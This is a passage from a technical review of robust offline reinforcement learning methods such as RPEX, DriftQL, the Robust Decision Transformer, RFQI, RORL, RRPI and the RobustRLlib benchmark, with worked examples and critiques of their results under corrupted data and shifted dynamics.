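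with the fraction limited to between −10,000 and 100. The correction penalises an action with a negative advantage, and the penalty is greatest if the policy that proposed it rarely would.

For example, two proposals could have Q-values of 1.0 and 0.5, with V at 0.8, 1/λ at 3 and κ at 0.1. PEX would then choose the worse action 18% of the time. If its policy gives that action a probability density of 0.01 and the better action a density of 0.5, the correction for the worse action is −3, and the chance of choosing it falls to about 7%.

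However, the formula can make the weight negative, which is invalid for a probability. This happens at a density of 0.001, where the correction is −30. The paper's derivation puts the correction inside the exponent, which prevents negative weights, but then moves it outside without justification. An implementation of the printed rule therefore needs an extra step, such as setting negative weights to zero.

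The table shows average scores over the 12 tests with random corruption.

| Offline method | Before online training | Continued training | PEX | RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 44.5 | 50.3 | 53.5 | 59.1 |
| RIQL | 58.4 | 54.9 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

RPEX with RIQL gained most with corrupted actions and rewards. With corrupted states, a million steps of online training raised the offline policy's score only from 19.7 to 22.5 on HalfCheetah, and lowered it from 32.2 to 30.5 on Walker2d and from 78.3 to 73.1 on Hopper.

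RPEX also uses a different rule for training the policy when states are corrupted, and makes four updates per step instead of one when actions are corrupted. Its gains in those tests therefore do not come from the correction alone, and a user would need to know which element is corrupted to choose the right settings. More severe online corruption widened the gap between RPEX and PEX. On Walker2d, with next-state noise at twice the usual scale in 30% of new transitions, PEX's score fell from 80.0 to 37.6, while RPEX's fell only to 77.8.

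### Random actions and Drift Q-Learning

The earlier comparison of IQL variants suggested that weighted imitation is safer on corrupted data than a search for high Q-values. Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Q-Learning*, obtained good results with a method that combines the two. Their policy network turns a state and random noise into an action. During training, it generates 32 candidate actions for each state. The recorded action attracts the candidates, which repel each other so that they do not all become the same. A separate term pushes them towards higher Q-values.

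The corruption test uses two tasks from OGBench, a newer collection of offline learning problems. In Cube, a robot arm handles a cube, and in AntMaze, a four-legged robot crosses a large maze. The experimenters replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions with uniformly random ones.

DriftQL had the highest success rate on Cube at every corruption level. On AntMaze, ReBRAC, which adds a simple imitation penalty to an actor-critic method, did better at the milder levels, and DriftQL overtook it only at 40% corruption. On clean data, DriftQL averaged 94% over five Cube tasks and 92% over five AntMaze tasks, compared with 91% and 81% for ReBRAC. ReBRAC's lead on AntMaze at the milder levels is surprising given these averages, but the corruption test used only one task from each group.

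Random actions in the data bias a network that averages over them. If actions range from −1 to 1, random ones average zero, so at 40% corruption the records of a correct action of 0.5 average 0.3. DriftQL's attraction has the same bias, which the Q-values have to correct. This may be why a method that searches for high values can do well here, as EDAC did with noisy actions on Hopper.

Houssaini and colleagues say that they modified the rule for collecting the data, but do not make clear whether the robots executed the random actions. If the robots did, the next states are the true consequences of those actions, and the dataset accurately records poor behaviour rather than containing false records. The test also leaves states, rewards and next states intact. The paper's baselines do not include RIQL or TRACER, so its results do not show how DriftQL compares with them.

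### Injected errors and natural ones

All four papers test their methods on data to which the experimenters added errors, not on data that were already faulty. The TRACER paper leaves more realistic corruption, including noise in human preference data, to future work. The difference between added and existing errors matters particularly for TRACER, because its prediction networks would fit a constant sensor error as if it were normal data, and its entropy measure would not reveal the error.

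## Robust Decision Transformer: learning from corrupted data without a value function

RIQL and TRACER try to protect the Bellman targets from false records. A Decision Transformer has no Bellman targets, because it treats a recorded trajectory as a sequence and learns to predict the next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. In *Robust Decision Transformer* (2024), whose conference version is titled *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues found that this design withstands some kinds of data corruption without any protection, and added three techniques to make it more robust. All their tests use corrupted data, and one also gives the trained policy noisy observations.

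### How a Decision Transformer chooses actions

Lili Chen and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer (DT) in 2021. It replaces each recorded reward with the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the trajectory. Three steps with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 have returns-to-go of 6, 5 and 3. The trajectory then becomes the sequence

R₀, s₀, a₀, R₁, s₁, a₁, …

A transformer, the type of network behind GPT language models, learns to predict each action from the current state, the current return-to-go and the preceding steps. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded action. To use the policy, the user sets a high target return. After each step, the program lowers the target by the reward just received and predicts the next action.

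This is imitation, as in behaviour cloning, except that the network also receives the preceding history and the return-to-go as inputs. A false record can't spread errors to other trajectories through V(s'), but it can still cause errors within its own. If the reward of 2 in the example becomes −30, the first two returns-to-go change to −26 and −27, while the third remains 3.

In long trajectories, such errors partly cancel. A HalfCheetah trajectory lasts 1,000 steps, and the usual random corruption replaces about 300 of its rewards with numbers between −30 and 30. A true return of 5,000 becomes roughly 3,500, give or take 300. The returns of other trajectories shrink by a similar proportion, so the good ones still look better than the bad ones. Near the end of a trajectory, however, few rewards remain in the sum, and a single false one can dominate it.

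A return-to-go counts only the rewards that followed in the same trajectory, so a DT lacks IQL's means of combining the good parts of several poor trajectories.

### The comparison with value-based methods

Xu and colleagues first compared the unmodified DT with other algorithms on medium-replay data from the three simulated robots, with 30% of the states, actions or rewards randomly corrupted. They used both the full datasets and 10% of the trajectories, which leaves only 20 trajectories for HalfCheetah. The table gives normalised scores averaged over the robots.

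| Method | States, full data | Actions, full data | Rewards, full data | States, 10% | Actions, 10% | Rewards, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 26.2 | 25.0 | 28.7 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| CQL | 30.6 | 25.2 | 37.2 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 11.1 |
| UWMSG | 8.2 | 47.4 | 51.3 | 6.6 | 15.8 | 9.4 |
| RIQL | 22.7 | 57.8 | 60.4 | 9.7 | 12.8 | 18.6 |
| DT | 42.1 | 52.4 | 52.3 | 20.1 | 19.3 | 24.2 |

With little data, DT had the highest average whichever element was corrupted. On the full datasets, it led only with corrupted states, and RIQL did better with corrupted actions and rewards.

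State corruption is harsher here than in Yang and colleagues' tests. Xu and colleagues store whole trajectories, so each false state is also the next state of the preceding transition. As a result, about 51% of the transitions used by a value-based method contain a false state or next state. Xu and colleagues say this is why UWMSG and RIQL did so badly with corrupted states.

The full-data comparison probably understates RIQL's performance. Xu and colleagues trained it for one million steps and acknowledge that it may need more on the full datasets. In RIQL's original tests of three million steps, it averaged above 70 both with corrupted actions and with corrupted rewards, well ahead of DT's scores here. The small-data result is more reliable, since they found that one million steps were enough there.

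Transformers don't always do better than other methods when data is scarce. *When should we prefer decision transformers for offline reinforcement learning* found that DT needed more data than CQL to learn competitive policies on standard benchmarks, although DT was more robust. In the corruption test that used 10% of the HalfCheetah data with false rewards, CQL also outscored DT, 30.4 to 9.3.

Not all of the advantage comes from doing without a value function. More transformer layers improved DT's scores on corrupted data, and a longer history helped on some tasks. When Xu and colleagues gave RIQL's policy the same transformer without changing its value networks, RIQL's overall score rose significantly. The same change did not help UWMSG.

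### Dropout and error-based weights

Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) predicts the reward as well as the action at each step. Predicting rewards helped Decision Transformer (DT) when states or actions were corrupted but hurt it when rewards were corrupted, so RDT's three additions also have to limit that harm.

The first is embedding dropout. The network converts each state, action and return-to-go into an embedding, a longer list of internal features. During training, RDT sets a random 10% or 20% of these features to zero so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Dropping parts of the raw data would lose more information, particularly for actions, which often have only a few dimensions. On Walker2d with false states, embedding dropout worked better than dropping whole states or single dimensions of them. Dropping half or more of the features reduced performance.

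The second addition gives each label a weight based on how badly the network predicts it. If δ is the distance between the predicted and the recorded action, the squared error has the weight

exp(−βδ²).

Rewards have the same kind of weight. Xu and colleagues set β to 1 for the three walking and running robots and to 30 for Kitchen, a set of tasks for a robot arm. For the actions in Adroit, where a robotic hand handles objects, they used values between 0.1 and 10.

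| Prediction error δ | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.741 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.368 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.407 | 0.0001 | practically 0 |

This is a stronger measure than RIQL's Huber loss, which only caps the influence of large errors. Here the influence is proportional to δ · exp(−βδ²), so it rises and then falls towards zero as the error δ grows in size. At β = 1, an error of 3 has less influence than an error of 0.1.

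### Replacing suspect labels

A label with a low weight still appears in the input for later predictions. The third addition, iterative data correction, therefore changes the dataset itself. RDT keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the prediction errors and computes

z = (δ − μ)/σ

for each label. From the 50th of 100 training epochs, it permanently replaces labels with an unusually high z by the network's own predictions. After correcting a reward, it recalculates the returns-to-go.

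The paper and the conference slides both treat an error as unusually high when its z-score z exceeds ζσ, whereas outlier rules normally compare z with a fixed number ζ. The printed condition uses the standard deviation twice, because z is already divided by σ. With μ = 0.2, σ = 0.1 and ζ = 6, the normal rule replaces labels with errors above 0.8, while the printed rule replaces those with errors above 0.26. The printed rule also depends on the units of the data, since measuring actions on a different scale changes σ but not z. The pseudocode in the appendix mentions only the z-score, and the table of settings lists ζ as 5 or 6, so neither settles which rule was used.

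A calculation suggests that the experiments did not use the normal rule with these settings. If the network predicts every true action exactly and 30% of the labels contain the benchmark's uniform noise, the false labels inflate σ so much that even the largest possible error is only about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. A threshold of 5 or 6 would then never detect a false label, whereas the printed rule could if σ is below about 0.5. Anyone who reuses the published ζ should take the condition from the released code.

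RDT corrects actions only when the experimenters have corrupted actions, and rewards only when they have corrupted rewards, so its user has to know which element is corrupted. It never corrects states. Predicting states lowered DT's scores on Kitchen and Adroit, perhaps because states have many more dimensions than actions (60 versus 9 in Kitchen), and replacing states with the predictions lowered the scores further.

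### Results on three groups of tasks

Xu and colleagues ran the main experiments on 10% of the trajectories for the three robots, 1% for Adroit and all of the Kitchen data, where the smallest dataset has only 19 trajectories. The table shows normalised scores averaged over three datasets per group and over separate corruption of states, actions and rewards.

| Data | RIQL, random | DT, random | RDT, random | RIQL, adversarial | DT, adversarial | RDT, adversarial |
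|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three robots, 10% | 13.7 | 21.2 | 28.0 | 12.1 | 20.2 | 25.7 |
| Kitchen | 35.4 | 33.7 | 47.3 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 46.4 |
| Adroit, 1% | 38.9 | 80.6 | 98.2 | 46.8 | 74.5 | 90.7 |
| All | 29.3 | 45.1 | 57.8 | 30.1 | 41.7 | 54.3 |

RDT improved on DT by 28% under random corruption and 30% under adversarial corruption, or 29% overall. It had the highest score in 24 of the 27 random tests. The largest gain came with adversarially corrupted actions, where the average rose from 22.1 to 45.3. One would expect this, since DT learns to imitate the recorded actions. The unmodified DT was slightly worse than RIQL on Kitchen, so DT's lead over value-based methods depends on the task.

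Xu and colleagues ran the ablations on one dataset from each group. Each of the three techniques on its own improved a DT that also predicts rewards, and the error-based weights helped most, but no single technique matched the full method. Removing any one of them from RDT lowered its performance. The weights alone helped an ordinary cloning network less, raising its average from 31.1 to 33.7 with random corruption and from 25.5 to 27.7 with adversarial corruption.

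A later experiment casts doubt on RDT's advantage over DT when states, actions and rewards are all adversarially corrupted. Xu and colleagues had reported that RDT beat DT by about 100% in this setting on Kitchen and Adroit. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the original paper, repeated this kind of test on twelve datasets, and RDT averaged 41.7 to DT's 47.8. The two were level on Kitchen, and about two thirds of the overall difference came from a single Adroit task, in which RDT scored 4.7 and DT 54.5. When the corruption of all three elements was random, RDT was far ahead, at 51.8 to 32.7.

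Liu and colleagues also tried deleting the corrupted samples, using perfect knowledge of which ones were corrupted. DT and RDT stopped working, because the deletions left gaps in the sequences they learn from. This supports RDT's choice to replace labels instead of removing them. Liu and colleagues' own method, ADG, repairs the data before any policy trains on it. It uses two diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise. The first identifies suspect samples from the surrounding steps, and the second, trained on the remaining samples, reconstructs the suspect ones. ADG can repair states, which RDT can't. With randomly corrupted states, ADG raised DT's average score from 45.0 to 58.3, above the 51.9 that RDT reached on the unrepaired data.

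### Noisy observations after training

Xu and colleagues also trained policies on data with random errors in all three elements, then tested them with false observations. The environment stayed the same, so this resembles a faulty sensor rather than a change in the dynamics. In one test, they added random noise to each observation. In the other, they drew 50 noisy copies of each observation and chose the one that most changed the action of a separate IQL policy.

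On Kitchen and Adroit, RDT remained stable up to the largest noise tested, while DT and RIQL lost much of their performance. RORL, which is designed for noisy observations but assumes clean training data, failed even at the lowest noise level because the dataset was corrupted. Embedding dropout may explain part of RDT's stability, since it trains the network to act on incomplete information, but the experiment did not isolate its effect. Xu and colleagues left improvements on the three walking and running robots to future work.

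### Rare actions that look like errors

RDT's weighting and correction both treat a label the network predicts badly as probably false, but the label may instead be rare and correct. Suppose 97 of 100 similar records contain the action 0, three contain the action 2, and only those three lead to success. A network that always predicts 0 has an error of 2 on the successful records, which at β = 1 reduces their weight to 0.018. The low weight stops the network from learning them, so the error stays high. The correction step may then overwrite them with 0, which would remove the dataset's only evidence that a better action exists.

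The return-to-go offers some protection. The three successful records have higher returns, so the network can learn to predict 2 when the target is high and 0 otherwise. But it has to learn this from only three records before the corrections begin, and the weights make that harder.

Xu and colleagues support their assumption with measurements from training. On Walker2d, false labels did have larger losses than true ones. Under action corruption, 80% to 90% of the labels that the correction step flagged at the 50th epoch were false, so 10% to 20% were correct. The values that replaced these correct labels may often have been close to them, since the average squared difference between corrected and original data fell almost to zero on three datasets. But losing a few decisive actions would barely change such an average, and the paper does not break down which correct labels the method overwrote.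 The only limitation it states is that the method does not correct states.

The benchmark gives limited evidence on how much this matters. The Adroit data come from experts, so unusual actions are seldom better than the usual ones. The medium-replay data are a fairer test because they contain much poor behaviour, and RDT still outperformed DT on them. Neither group of datasets was designed to include a rare action that success depends on.

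### High returns that came from luck

Conditioning a DT on a high return works only if good actions caused the high returns in the data. Suppose the choice is between the earlier gamble, which returns 100 one time in ten, and a safe action that always returns 20. Every recording with a return of 100 contains the gamble, so a DT conditioned on 100 will gamble every time and get 10 on average. IQL's Q-function averages over outcomes and would therefore give the safe action a higher value.

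*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, 2022) describes this failure and proposes a remedy called ESPER. ESPER groups similar trajectories so that each group's average return does not depend on chance, then replaces each trajectory's return with its group's average. In the example, the gambles would all get a return of 10. ESPER achieved returns much closer to the requested ones than DT did in the puzzle game 2048 and in Connect Four against a partly random opponent. A deliberate opponent causes a related problem, because a high return may only mean that the opponent played badly. *Adversarial Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training on minimax returns, which assume the opponent's best reply.

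The corruption tests use simulated robots with almost no randomness, so RDT's scores there don't measure this weakness. None of RDT's three additions addresses it, because they are designed for corrupted data and a lucky return is recorded correctly. *When should we prefer decision transformers for offline reinforcement learning* found that CQL was the better choice when outcomes vary a lot and the data are poor.

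## Robustness to environments that change after training

RIQL, TRACER and RDT try to limit the harm from corrupted data. When the environment changes after training, the data may all be accurate but out of date, so researchers instead choose a set of environments where the policy might be used and train it to perform as well as possible in the worst of them.

### Robust decision processes

A robust decision process replaces the single environment of an ordinary decision process with a set of possible ones. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, build this set around the environment that produced the data, which they call the nominal model. For each state and action, the nominal model gives a distribution P° over next states. The uncertainty set contains every distribution P with

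D(P, P°) ≤ ρ.

Here D is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn P° into P, so at ρ = 0.2 an adversary may move up to 0.2. The robust value of a policy is its return in the worst environment in the set, and training looks for the policy with the highest robust value. This is a case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which optimises for the worst distribution within a stated distance of the observed one. (Researchers also apply DRO to the preference pairs that train language models.)

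The calculation is manageable because the adversary usually chooses separately for each state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. The Bellman target then becomes

r + γ · min E_P[V(s')],

where the minimum is over all P in the set for that state and action. Repeating this backup converges to a unique solution, as it does with ordinary Bellman targets. But Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, warn that separate choices can make the result overly conservative. A worn joint is equally worn at every step, whereas this adversary can weaken the left leg in one state and the right leg in the next.

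### A worst-case backup by hand

Suppose that an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. With no immediate reward and no discounting, its ordinary value is 9. An adversary who may move 0.2 of the probability moves it from the good state to the bad one, so the worst case is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Suppose there is also a safe action that always leads to a state worth 8.9. An ordinary learner prefers the gamble, which is worth 9 on average. The total variation distance lets the adversary use any next state, including one that the action has never led to, so the safe action's value also falls in the worst case, to 0.8 × 8.9, or 7.12. The robust learner prefers the safe action because the gamble's worst case is 7.

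The choice of distance determines which changes the policy is prepared for. Some work uses the KL divergence, which lets the adversary change only the probabilities of next states that were already possible. Under this distance, the safe action would keep its full value of 8.9. In a simulated robot, an action almost always has the same outcome, so a KL set contains little besides the nominal model.

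Total variation has a different problem with such robots. If a slightly heavier robot ends its step a centimetre from where the lighter one would, the two distributions have no next state in common, and their total variation distance is 1 however small the displacement. A set with ρ = 0.2 excludes the heavier robot but includes one that jumps to a distant state a fifth of the time. Training against such jumps may still help with a heavier load, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover that case. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it also accounts for how far the probability moves.

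### Estimation error and double pessimism

The example treated the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 as known, but an offline learner has to estimate them. Suppose nine of the ten records of the gamble in the dataset lead to the good state. The true probability of the good state could easily be 0.7. An adversary who moves 0.2 of the probability away from the good state would then reduce the value to 5, but the robust backup around the estimate gives 7. The backup allows for a shift of only 0.2, and the estimation error is already that large, so there is no margin left for change after training.

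Double pessimism makes separate allowances for estimation error and for changes in the environment. With ten records, two standard errors of the estimate are about 0.2. Subtracting both this and the adversary's 0.2 leaves a probability of 0.5 for the good state and a value of 5. With 1,000 records, two standard errors are about 0.02 and the value is 6.8. More data never reduces the adversary's 0.2, because records of the old environment put no limit on how much the new one may differ.

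Shi and Chi gave an early analysis in their 2022 paper *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*. They assume finitely many states and actions and a KL uncertainty set. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty from each worst-case backup, and the penalty shrinks as the number of records grows. They prove that the amount of data the algorithm needs is close to the minimum for any algorithm, apart from a factor that depends on the horizon.

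In *Double Pessimism Is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Blanchet, Lu and colleagues extended the idea beyond tabular problems. Their method collects all the nominal models that fit the data well enough, surrounds each with its own uncertainty set, and scores a policy by its return in the worst environment in any of these sets. The guarantee requires the data to cover the states that the best robust policy would visit, both in the nominal environment and in the changed ones. This is demanding because a robot with a heavier load, for example, may lean further forward than it ever did during recording, and the dataset has no records of how to recover from that posture.

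### Robust fitted Q-iteration

Searching through every distribution in the uncertainty set at every backup would be impractical, and an offline learner has data from only one of them. Panaganti and colleagues avoid the search with a dual form, an equivalent problem in which the only unknown is a number η. If the worst state has a value of 0, the worst-case average of V(s') equals the largest value, over all η, of

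E[min(V(s'), η)] − ρη.

The average E is over the nominal distribution, so the recorded next states are enough to estimate it. The formula caps good outcomes at η and then subtracts a charge of ρη. For the gamble with ρ = 0.2:

| η | Average after capping | Charge ρη | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| 12 | 9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |

The maximum is 7, the same as in the direct calculation.

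Each state-action pair needs its own η, so robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI) trains a function g(s,a) to supply it. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Set V(s') to the highest Q-value in each recorded next state.
2. Train g to maximise the average of min(V(s'), g(s,a)) − ρ · g(s,a) over the dataset.
3. Fit Q by least squares to the targets r + γ[min(V(s'), g(s,a)) − ρ · g(s,a)].

For the gamble, g is 10, so a record that leads to the good state has a target of 8 and one that leads to the bad state has a target of −2. Their weighted average, 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 2, is again 7.

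Panaganti and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is close to the best robust policy if the data cover every state-action pair that any policy could reach in the nominal environment. RFQI relies on this coverage and does not separately account for estimation error. The proof also assumes a fail state, which gives no reward and cannot be escaped, such as a robot lying on the floor. The 0 in the formula is the value of this state. Without a fail state, the formula would require a search for the worst state in the whole environment.

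In an environment without randomness, the dual form has an unexpected consequence. If an action always leads to the same s', the best η is V(s') itself, and the target becomes

r + γ(1 − ρ) · V(s').

This is the ordinary Bellman target with a smaller discount factor. At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.3, the effective factor is 0.693, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for less than 3% of its full value instead of 90%. A policy trained to value only the next few rewards may be unable to keep a good gait. The equivalence won't be exact with neural networks, because they generalize across similar states, but it suggests that RFQI could discount future rewards far too heavily for the simulated robots.

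Panaganti and colleagues report that RFQI outperforms earlier methods on standard benchmark problems. But *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests nine methods on D4RL tasks with noise added to the dynamics, and RFQI averaged only 30.9, compared with 60.7 for CQL and 77.7 for ROMBRL, the paper's own method. ROMBRL learns a model of the environment and pushes it towards transitions that hurt the policy, while keeping it close to the data. TRACER, which is designed to be robust to false records, scored 44.1, also below CQL, so these results give no sign that this robustness carries over to noisy dynamics.

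### Smoothing against false observations

A policy can also fail in an unchanged environment because its sensors give false readings. *RORL* (2022) addresses this problem without needing a worst-case environment. According to *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), RORL's training penalises the policy and the Q-functions for changing much within a small distance of each recorded state. It also lowers the Q-values at these nearby states where an ensemble of ten Q-functions disagrees. For example, a policy that outputs a torque of 0.5 at a joint angle of 0.10 should output nearly the same torque at 0.11, so that a sensor error of 0.01 has little effect.

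RORL was tested by attacking its observations with increasing strength and averaging the normalised scores over all strengths. Using the medium datasets, it averaged 43.6 on HalfCheetah, 71.2 on Walker2d and 60.7 on Hopper across five kinds of attack. The Walker2d and Hopper averages were more than 10 points above EDAC's. RORL's Walker2d score ranged from 94.1 under the mildest kind of attack to 43.3 under the most damaging.

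Smoothing keeps the action nearly constant when the observation changes slightly. A heavier load, by contrast, may require a different torque for the same observation. Smoothing also hurts where neighbouring states need different actions, such as just before and just after a foot touches the ground. It assumes accurate training data, which is why RORL failed in the tests of RDT.

### Robust regularised policy iteration

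Lin and colleagues build the uncertainty set from the data instead of choosing a radius. Their method, robust regularised policy iteration (RRPI), trains an ensemble of models that each predict the next state and reward. For every state and action, the backup uses the lowest target from any model. If four models give targets of 9.0, 8.9, 9.1 and 9.0, the backup uses 8.9, which is close to the others. If they give 9.0, 8.5, 9.2 and 3.0, it uses 3.0, and the policy learns to avoid the action.

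The value of a next state is

α · log E_μ[exp(Q(s',a')/α)],

where μ is a reference policy and α sets how closely the new policy must stay to it. This expression lies between the average Q-value under μ and the highest one. For two equally likely actions worth 10 and 0, it gives 9.3 at α = 1 and 6.2 at α = 10. The improved policy is proportional to μ(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/α), the same form as the policy that IQL imitates. IQL weights the recorded behaviour, but RRPI uses its own previous policy as μ and replaces it after each round, so over many rounds it can move far from the recorded behaviour.

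Lin and colleagues prove that the worst-case return never falls from one round to the next. Each new policy maximises its worst-case return minus a penalty for its distance from the old one. The old policy has no penalty, so the new policy's worst-case return must be at least as high as the old one's, even after subtracting the penalty. The proof assumes that each round finds the exact optimum, which neural networks do not guarantee.

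On 18 D4RL datasets, RRPI averaged 89.1, against 88.2 for PMDB, the next-best method, and 73.7 for CQL. RRPI did better than PMDB on 11 datasets, but its lead in the average comes entirely from one of them, Walker2d medium-replay, where it scored 96.4 and PMDB 79.9. On HalfCheetah, PMDB did better on five of the six datasets. Many of the baseline scores come from the original papers, not from new runs.

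The ablation gives clearer evidence that choosing the worst model matters. When Lin and colleagues replaced the worst model with a randomly chosen one, the score fell on all 18 datasets, typically by about 10%, and by 72% on Hopper's random data. Variation between runs also grew, by a factor of up to 34.

None of these tests changes the environment after training, so they give no direct evidence about deployment shift. Lin and colleagues suggest that the results indicate better resilience to extreme changes in the dynamics, but there is reason to doubt this because RRPI's worst case allows for estimation error, not for later change. The uncertainty set depends on disagreement between the models, which occurs where data are scarce, so it shrinks to almost nothing where data are plentiful. A robot with a newly worn joint would therefore get hardly any protection if it walked only through familiar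 states.

### What preparing for the worst costs

A robust policy gives up some return whenever the environment does not change. The table shows how low a safe action's value can be before the robust learner stops preferring it to the gamble worth 9.

| Radius ρ | Worst case of the gamble | Lowest acceptable safe value | Largest loss if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 8.75 | 0.25 |
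| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The loss grows slowly at first and then steeply, so a moderate radius can be cheap and an excessive one very expensive.

Approximations can make the set larger than its radius suggests. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, study policies that imitate expert demonstrations. One of their two methods replaces the set of environments with a simpler set of distributions over the states that the expert would visit. If the adversary may move a share ε' of the probability at each step, the distribution of visited states can move by up to

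γε' / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, a 1% change per step allows a 99% change in the visited states. The simpler set also includes distributions that no environment could produce. Their second method excludes these but requires more computation. In their tests, both methods did much better than standard imitation when the dynamics changed and remained competitive when the dynamics stayed the same.

Somebody still has to choose the radius, and the dataset can't guide that choice because it contains no information about later changes. An engineer may be able to estimate how much friction or weight will vary, but that estimate is hard to convert into a total variation distance. Chen and colleagues set RFQI's radius to 0.5 for Hopper and a door-opening task, and to 0.3 for their other tasks. At ρ = 0.5, the algorithm has to evaluate even an action that always works as if it failed half the time.

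### RobustRLlib: one set of shifts for many methods

Robustness papers usually test their own method on their own choice of shifts, so their results are hard to compare. *RobustRLlib*, published in October 2026, puts 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones into one library and tests them on 273 perturbation configurations. Eight of the robust algorithms are offline methods, and five of these extend IQL. The library does not include RIQL, TRACER or RDT.

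The benchmark applies nearly all its shifts at deployment. Each algorithm trains on the unchanged task with five random seeds, and the frozen policy then runs for 20 episodes in each configuration. The benchmark introduces reward errors and delays during training instead, because they would not affect a frozen policy. It therefore measures a different kind of robustness from the corruption tests of Yang and colleagues.

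The main comparison uses 220 configurations, half of them for offline methods. Each offline dataset holds about a million transitions. The datasets cover the three walking and running robots, a robot hand that opens a door, a point that moves through a maze, and a lunar lander. Chen and colleagues group the shifts into four levels, Q1 to Q4. The table gives examples from the offline tasks.

| Task and shift | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
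|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three robots: gravity, body dimensions or motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% | ±40% |
| Door: latch friction | 2 times | 3 times | 4 times | 5 times |
| Maze: dry friction | 30 N | 45 N | 60 N | 75 N |
| Lunar lander: wind | 5 or 10 N | 15 N | 20 N | 25 or 30 N |

The robust algorithms scored higher than the standard ones at every level of shift, but both groups did worse as the shifts grew. With online and offline methods pooled, the robust algorithms' lead fell from 10.3 points at Q1 to a low of 5.1 points at Q4, where the shifts were largest and users would most need robustness.

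Part of the lead at Q1 exists because DR-SAC, one of the strongest online methods, trains in simulators with randomly varied physics. For the three robots, its training varied gravity, body dimensions and motor strength by up to 10%, the same range as Q1. DR-SAC had therefore already practised under the Q1 conditions, which an offline method has no opportunity to do.

### Plain IQL against its robust versions

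The pooled lead also reflects how good the underlying algorithms are. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues compared each method with the algorithm it extends, under the same conditions. The table shows the gains over plain IQL, in points of normalised score, averaged over the four shift levels.

| Method | What it adds to IQL | Gain over IQL | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA-IQL | Training against an adversary that falsifies observations | +3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
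| RSC-IQL | Rewritten records that break accidental correlations | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |
| ROMB, FWM and PLR-PVL, averaged | Learned models of the dynamics that generate further training data | +2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |

Only ATLA-IQL has a gain over IQL that is clearly above zero. The three methods with learned models averaged 9.8 points above the six standard algorithms, but only 2.5 of those points are a gain over IQL, the algorithm they started from. The other 7.3 are IQL's own lead over the standard algorithms, so most of the apparent robustness of these methods was already present in IQL.

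The same averages imply a poor result for RFQI. ATLA-IQL, RFQI and RORL together averaged only 2.9 points above the standard algorithms. ATLA-IQL must have been about 11 points above them, so RFQI and RORL averaged about 1 point below them and more than 8 points below plain IQL. Chen and colleagues treat RORL as their strongest offline robust method, which suggests that RFQI accounts for most of the deficit. RFQI also scored low in the comparison that introduced ROMBRL.

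Online methods gained more over their base algorithms, averaging 5.5 and 6.6 points for the two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that offline methods gain less because fixed datasets cover little of what happens after a shift, and because their conservative updates may limit improvement. The first explanation fits the theory of double pessimism, whose guarantees require data from the states that the policy would reach in the changed environments.

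Unequal training budgets complicate comparisons between individual methods. IQL and its extensions trained for a million updates. RORL trained for three million on the robots and the door, as in its original settings. RFQI trained for only 500,000 but kept the best policy from its run, whereas other methods had to use their last policy.

### Stated targets and measured strengths

Each method in the library has a stated target, the kind of shift it was designed for. In the main comparison, these targets partly predicted which methods did best. Methods that explicitly model changes in the dynamics, such as DR-SAC (online) and FWM (offline), did best when the dynamics changed.

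A second set of 44 configurations, all on Hopper, tested different kinds of shift separately. DR-SAC did best when the dynamics changed and also when the robot's actions were delayed. ATLA-SA-PPO, another online method, is meant to handle false observations, and it did best both on those and on disturbed actions. Among the offline methods, the best one varied with the kind of shift. Chen and colleagues conclude that the kind of shift a method is meant to handle does not reliably predict where it will do best.

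ATLA-IQL was the only offline method that clearly improved on its base algorithm, IQL, even though it was designed for false observations and none of the 220 main configurations falsifies an observation. The configurations change conditions such as gravity, friction, wind and motor strength, or interfere with the actions. RFQI, which is designed for changes in the dynamics, did badly. One possible reason for ATLA-IQL's gain is that training on slightly false observations makes a policy less sensitive in general. A robot under stronger gravity drifts into slightly unfamiliar states, and it may recover if its policy does not change its actions sharply in response.

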